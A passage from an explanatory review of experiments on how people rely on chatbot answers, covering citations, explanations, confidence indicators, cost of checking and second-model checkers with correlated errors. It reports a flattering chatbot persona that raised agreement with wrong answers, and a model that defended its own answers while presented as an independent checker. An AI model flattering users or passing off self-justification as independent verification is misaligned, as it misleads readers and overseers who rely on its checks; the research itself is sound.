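Kim and colleagues studied what people did with the answers by asking participants eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Half of Theta's responses came with an explanation of up to a paragraph, and half came with three clickable sources. The researchers took the sources from Perplexity and found that they were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. Participants could open the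 sources but were asked not to do their own searches.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people agree with Theta more often, whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when Theta was right and less often when it was wrong, which is what developers of systems that cite sources hope for.

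Even so, most people who saw sources accepted the wrong answer. Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between the two rows with explanations. There, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six points, to 77%. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

(Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Some of the agreement in the right-hand column therefore comes from people who would have made the same mistake without Theta.)

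Opening the sources seems to have helped. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% for those who had no sources. Those who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, even though the pages they opened were relevant and mostly accurate. Participants again chose for themselves whether to click, so part of the difference may be because careful people were more likely to do so. Participants who clicked also spent longer on each question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't.

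Some readers seem to have treated the presence of sources as a sign of reliability without opening them. In written comments, 29 participants said they went against Theta because it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Judging answers this way could not help in this experiment, because the researchers had added sources at random to right and wrong answers. It might work slightly better with a real system, if true claims are easier to find sources for, but a system that attaches a link to everything can still fool readers who do this.

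Readers could also catch some mistakes from the response alone, because three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said "yes" and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with these three responses 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong responses with a consistent explanation.

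### Why the experiments seem to disagree

These experiments seem to show that citations lead people to trust answers more than they should, but also help them spot mistakes. The two findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things in different conditions.

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nine on policy and public problems | Anything participants chose to ask | Difficult yes-or-no facts |
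| Answers | Written by Google's system, at least two with errors | Written by GPT-4, accuracy not assessed | Half wrong by design |
| Sources | Clickable links, sometimes one of them bad | Web addresses, relevant or random | Three real, relevant pages |
| Outcome | Ratings of the answer | Rating of trust | Whether people gave the chatbot's answer |

Much of the difference between the studies' findings comes from which outcome they measured. Kim and colleagues also asked for ratings, and those results resembled the other two studies'. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding sources raised the rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. The same sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points. People can think better of a response because it has sources and still use those sources to reject it.

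In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check succeeds. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides. All 18 studies in the review's summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. Most of the studies therefore can't show whether people who rejected a wrong answer had checked it or just disliked it.

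In these terms, a citation can have two opposite effects. It may make a reader less skeptical and so less inclined to check, but it also makes checking easier. Suppose that a share *k* of readers check. Adding sources makes each of them less likely to accept a wrong answer by an amount *b*, and makes each of the others more likely to accept it by an amount *a*. The overall change in how often readers accept wrong answers is

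(1 − *k*) × *a* − *k* × *b*

If a quarter of readers check, citations reduce errors only if *b* is more than three times *a*. If a tenth check, *b* has to be more than nine times *a*. The same citations could therefore reduce errors in a setting where people check often and increase them where people rarely check.

Kim and colleagues found no sign of harm to people who didn't click the sources. When Theta was wrong, these people answered correctly slightly more often than people who had no sources (24% against 19.5%). This is reassuring, though people who skip the sources may differ from the average reader in other ways. The studies of stated trust don't settle whether sources cause harm either, because a trust rating of 8 instead of 7.7 may never change a decision.

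The task also affects whether checking is worthwhile. A page about South America can answer a question about Brazil's population, but opening a link won't settle whether gun control reduces crime. Participants in the other two experiments also weren't asked for a correct answer, so they had little reason to spend a minute reading. If most of GPT-4's answers were correct, people who trusted them slightly more because of a citation may have formed more accurate beliefs.

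Finally, checking the sources can correct a wrong answer only if the sources are good enough. Kim and colleagues supplied relevant pages that usually contained the right information, whether or not Theta's answer was right. When a real system gets something wrong, it may have taken the error from the page it cites, and opening that page will then appear to confirm the mistake. None of the three experiments measured what people finally decided when wrong answers came with sources that appeared to support them. That case would be the most useful to test, because citations could do the most harm there.

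### A friendly chatbot and an open browser

Readers are not limited to the sources an answer supplies, so one might expect overreliance to disappear when they can search the whole web. Yazan and colleagues tested this in their experiment with the browser extension. The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, with a small payment for each question. A chatbot gave every participant three right answers and three wrong ones, all with links. The researchers had picked questions that confuse both chatbots and search engines, such as which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. (The answer is a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.)

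Participants still depended heavily on the chatbot. After adjusting for the other factors the researchers measured, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how well people would have done by searching alone.

People also rejected right answers. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer, whether it was right or wrong, so their sense of which questions were hard was a poor guide to which answers to reject.

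The experiment also varied the chatbot's manner. Half of the participants used a neutral version, and half used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Both versions made the same factual claims. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with it.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to overreliance, but warmth raised agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right, and that increase only just missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also had no reliable effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, which is possible because someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose one of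 the two other wrong options. A friendly tone is still a poor reason to agree because, like a citation that nobody opens, it can raise agreement without making the answer any better.

Visiting more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found that people who clicked on sources did better, but in that study the researchers had supplied relevant pages that tended to be accurate. In the study with ordinary web pages, people searched on topics where the web was misleading, and the researchers had taken the wrong options from common search results. A reader who checks such a question may well find a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake.

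Using other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, which the paper lists among its main findings. But the link was clear only when the first chatbot was right, and consulting another AI tool had no reliable effect when the first chatbot was wrong. The second tool may therefore mostly have reassured people who already had the correct answer.

Neither study found that people checked wrong answers more often than right ones. When Theta gave an answer and sources without an explanation, participants opened a source 28.2% of the time if the answer was right and 27.9% if it was wrong. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people looked at other websites, which depended most on the person.

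## Deciding what to check and making the check cheaper

Few people check every claim in a long answer, and doing so would waste time because many checks are more trouble than the errors they prevent. Readers have to choose which claims to check, and developers can make those checks quicker and more informative.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check a claim depends on four quantities:

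- *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one.
- *L* is the loss from acting on the claim if it is wrong.
- *c* is the cost of checking, which is mostly time.

Checking pays when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and that a reader values their time at £20 an hour. A good citation opens at the right passage, so a check takes three minutes (£1) and catches 90% of errors. A poor citation opens the home page of a large website, so the reader searches for 20 minutes (£6.67) and catches only 40% of errors, sometimes because they never find the relevant page. The table shows how much a check saves on average, before subtracting its cost.

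| What depends on the claim | Good citation (cost £1) | Poor citation (cost £6.67) |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly argument about a film's release date (*L* = £2) | 9p, so skip it | 4p, so skip it |
| A £200 hotel deposit | £9, so check | £4, so skip it |
| A £600 flight that can't be refunded | £27, so check | £12, so check |

Dividing *c* by *p* × *d* gives the smallest loss that justifies a check. It is about £22 with the good citation and £333 with the poor one. If the loss is between those amounts, the poor citation makes it sensible to accept the claim unchecked, even though the chatbot is no more accurate.

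The value of *d* also depends on which error the reader is worried about. Opening the cited page has a high *d* if the model may have misread it, but a *d* close to zero if the page itself may be wrong. In that case, the reader needs to search for an independent source, which takes more work.

Readers can only guess at these numbers, but a rough guess is often good enough because *L* can range from pennies to a patient's life, while *c* rarely varies as much.

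The rule assumes that a reader who discovers an error avoids the whole loss. A check is worthless if its result would not change what the reader does, just as a forecast is useless to someone who will take an umbrella anyway. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner's reliability before relying on it. Testing was the wrong choice in 32 of them, and in 17 neither available test would have reduced later costs. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and saved 0.046 on average, yet six of the seven models paid for it.

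A reader can also choose how thoroughly to check, by looking at a quotation, reading the page around it or studying the whole document. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for this choice, in which each more thorough check must be worth its extra cost. Suppose that, for the £600 flight, reading a passage catches 70% of errors for £1 and reading the whole document catches 90% for £20. Catching the extra 20% of errors is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × £600 = £6 but costs another £19, so the reader should stop at the passage.

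Ryser and colleagues found that a quarter of their participants decided whether to verify an answer by considering the consequences of an error. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether effort and reward also matter. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explaining the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance when the maze was easy, but it did when the maze was harder, because following the explanation then took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the researchers made explanations easier to follow or paid more for correct answers. Some people therefore accept wrong answers because they have judged, perhaps correctly, that checking isn't worth the effort, rather than out of carelessness.

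### What spot checks can show

The decision rule selects individual claims to check. To estimate how reliable a whole report is, a reader can check a random sample of its claims instead.

If *k* randomly chosen claims are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*k* at 95% confidence, because at that rate a sample of *k* claims would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. This upper limit is about 10% after 30 checks with no errors, and 1% after 300. If one of the claims is wrong, the limit rises to about 4.7/*k*, or 16% for 30 checks.

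These limits assume that a check always catches an error if there is one. If a check catches only a share *d* of errors, the limit becomes 3/(*k* × *d*). With *d* at 0.8, the error rate could still be as high as 12.5% after thirty clean checks. A poor citation makes errors harder to catch, so it weakens spot checks as well as checks on single claims.

Readers also have to choose the claims at random, which people rarely do. Dates and names are tempting to check because they are easy to look up. Suppose a report has 60 claims that are easy to check, of which 2% are wrong, and 40 that are hard to check, of which 30% are wrong. Overall, about 13% of its claims are wrong. A reader who checks 30 of the easy claims has about a 55% chance of finding no errors and concluding, falsely, that the error rate is below 10%. If the reader checks 30 claims chosen at random from the whole report, the chance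 of finding no errors is about 1%.

A reader who checks only suspicious claims will probably overestimate the output's error rate if many of them are wrong. If none are, the reader has still learned little about the claims that looked plausible, where a fluent model's errors are hardest to notice.

Checking suspicious claims still helps find errors, because *p* is higher for them, but the result is not a sound estimate for the whole report. To find errors and also get an estimate, a reader can first check every claim that could cause a serious loss, then use a random number generator to choose a sample of the rest to check. The 3/*k* limit applies only to the claims the sample was drawn from. It does not cover the next report, which may be about a harder subject.

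Splitting a check into smaller ones can help when an argument is too long for any reader to assess in one go. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves that checking individual steps can be reliable enough when a single check of the whole claim on the same budget is not, provided each step is easy enough to check. But extra checks also make the reader more likely to reject a sound argument. A reader who rejects 2% of sound steps would reject a sound ten-step argument about 18% of the time.

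### Do explanations help only if people can verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that the explanations builders often add to answers improve readers' decisions only to the extent that they let readers verify the answers. They were writing about AI systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. Their standard of success was complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

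In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a path to the exit and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. A person can therefore accept the AI's good answers quickly and spend time only on the mazes it gets wrong. The pair can do better than the person alone, even if the AI is the less accurate of the two.

Highlighted text can work the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can see that the answer is right. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still can't tell whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The highlighting shows what influenced the AI, but it may make a wrong answer look reasonable.

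Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. By their classification, explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and people achieved complementary performance in all five. People did not achieve it in 21 of the other 24 tasks. They did in the remaining three, but they also achieved it there when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

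Verification comes in degrees. An explanation that draws 90% of the path through a maze may still save enough effort to help. Verification can also work in only one direction, since a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. And for some questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, nothing available when the decision is made can verify the answer.

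One weakness of this evidence is that Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the experiments' results had been published. For example, two of the studies asked people multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the table counts the AI's arguments as allowing verification only in the study where people could interact with the AI. That may well be right, but with only five successes, a few such judgments matter a lot.

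In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reject the principle that an explanation is useful only if it helps people verify an answer. They argue that an explanation can be useful without revealing the right answer, if it helps people make better use of what they already know. For example, telling a doctor that a system is often wrong doesn't verify any of its diagnoses, but it may lead the doctor to rely more on examining the patient.

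Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalyzed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Fok and Weld class this kind of highlighting as not allowing verification. The rise in accuracy doesn't establish complementary performance, because people may still do worse than the AI alone. Highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so much of the gain may not have come from seeing which words had influenced the AI. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by at most 2 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say this is because the explanations added little to what people could already work out.

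The two sides agree most about answers with citations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that verifiability corresponds to usefulness when an explanation directly reveals the fact at issue, as a good passage from a reliable source does. Their objection is stronger when no passage could settle the matter, as with a forecast or a choice between treatments. For these, a builder may help more by reporting how often the system has been right in similar cases.

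### The document, a few passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence directly. They recruited 162 people in the US and gave them a table of details that an AI had taken from three news articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study and its main finding. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong by design. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each kind of evidence:

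- the full article as a PDF, which they could search
- the three paragraphs of the article that best matched the answer's wording
- an explanation by a language model of why the answer was appropriate

The last two rows of the table show roughly how many wrong answers each group caught, calculated from the experiment's figures for how often people judged correctly and how often they accepted an answer.

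| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted (about 70% were right) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

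Checking answers against passages instead of the full article cut the time by more than a quarter, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People who read explanations were faster still, but they missed more than half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy doesn't show this because most answers were right, and they accepted nearly all of those.

The best kind of evidence therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. Out of 100 answers, the explanation group would accept about 18 wrong ones and reject 1 right one, while the passage group would accept about 6 wrong ones and reject 11 right ones. For a drug dose, passages are clearly better, since the reader can look again at an answer rejected by mistake. But passages are less complete than the full article. On answers that summarized or listed several points, people with the full article did better than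 those with explanations. They also seemed to do better than those with passages, although that difference was not statistically reliable. A sensible design shows the passages first and links to the whole document.

The experiment probably understates how useful explanations can be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and the researchers instructed it to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. The results therefore apply to one-sided defenses presented as independent checks, which could also occur in a real product. An explanation that gives the case for and against an answer might work better.

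The researchers also excluded people who did not open the evidence often enough, so the results show how well each kind of evidence works for people who look at it. Many readers of real answers don't look at the evidence.

### Marking what to doubt

Some systems try to direct readers' attention by marking how reliable an answer is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such marks, which they call factuality indicators, on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with one of the following:

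- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a confidence of 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with wording in the answer that suggested high or low confidence

People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when its indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the right ones 3.78 and the wrong ones 3.63. One wrong answer told them to water a snake plant every day and put it in direct sunlight. Most differences between the types of indicator were small, and answers with an indicator often scored no differently from answers without one. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, trust depended heavily on its correctness, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. Trust fell especially far when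 a wrong answer had come with high confidence.

The experiment could not show whether indicators help people catch errors. Right and wrong answers both appeared with high and low confidence, so the indicators contained no information about accuracy. Participants also saw only screenshots, so they could not open the sources. The experiment measured first impressions, which an indicator can shift slightly whether or not it is accurate.

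People can also misunderstand a confidence score. In interviews with eight people, some took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, and so saw no need to check it. A builder who shows a percentage should explain what it measures.

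In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that marks doubtful words, sentences and longer passages in an answer, as well as statements that seem to conflict. A panel ranks these by how much they need checking. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web.

Eighteen people each checked two long answers for a teammate, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to make exactly five checks on each answer. Both displays estimated sentence support with the same method, so the comparison mainly tests how they present uncertainty.

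| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final notes, out of 5 | 3.59 | 2.75 |

In terms of the decision rule, U-Lens raised *p* for the claims people chose to check and lowered *c*. It did not clearly raise *d*, because the study was small and the difference in correct judgments was not statistically reliable. The researchers also left out answers that were nearly free of errors. In such answers, more of the marked text would be correct, so people would waste more checks.

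U-Lens makes the sampling problem worse. Participants worried that they would overlook mistakes in unmarked text, and one said that if such a sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Five checks of marked text also provide almost no evidence of how many errors remain elsewhere. A builder could address both problems by adding a few randomly chosen unmarked sentences to the list.

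### Asking a second model to check

Having a second model check every claim costs much less than paying a person to do it. In *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026), a search engine for biomedical questions, one model writes an answer from ten PubMed abstracts and cites them. A separate entailment model then checks whether each claim follows from the abstract it cites.

Automatic judges are often wrong about individual sentences, but a second model's general accuracy is not what matters most here. The question is how often it catches the errors that the first model makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

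*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and 0.5% of false claims pass both models. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, about 2.1% pass both. The second model then catches about 79% of the first one's errors, rather than the 95% it would catch if their errors were independent. The true figure may be lower still. Both models in those tests judged claims from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

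Choosing a checker from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. In tests that read the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activations. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two were related.

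Other studies also find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models, even from different companies, tended to share more of their errors. A model acting as judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

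Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one text implied another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking whether a source supports a claim. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

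With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors may be matters of interpretation, because the correct label was the one most of 100 people chose, and the test deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

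A checker's errors are more likely to be independent of the writer's when the checker uses different evidence or a different method. A checker that answers from memory may repeat the writer's misconceptions, while one that compares the claim with the cited passage may detect a conflict. The writer and checker can still misread the passage in the same way, and the comparison won't reveal whether the passage itself is false. Software that looks up a reference or searches for a quotation is not subject to such misconceptions, but it can settle only narrow questions.

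Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The builder asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to say yes, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts. It can't detect the rest, in which both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

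A second model also has to be worth its cost. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that checking references with language models costs about a hundred times as much as using rule-based tools, and that agents making several calls cost another two to five times more without a proportionate improvement. When few references are bad, false alarms outnumber correct flags. The paper recommends language models mainly where bad references are common or a person reviews what the models flag.

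In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show how to combine a check that takes little effort with a more demanding one, such as inspection by a person. The best policy uses two thresholds. The system accepts answers that the easier check scores above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest for the demanding check. In their experiments on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, this was about as reliable as using the demanding check every time, and took much less effort. The policy depends on the easier check's scores being well calibrated. If the answering model and the checking model confidently share an error, the answer would score above the upper threshold and skip the demanding check.

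A reader who sees "checked by a second model" still has to trust that the check took place, that the checker saw the right part of the source, that it was told to test the claim rather than defend it, and that it doesn't share the first model's errors. The experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests that such a message can raise trust even when the supposed checker is the same model arguing for its own answer. A builder can give readers better grounds for trust by publishing how many of the first model's errors the checker catches, as judged by people who haven't seen the checker's verdicts. If the builder also shows the source passage beside each verdict, a reader with a lot at stake can check the claim directly.
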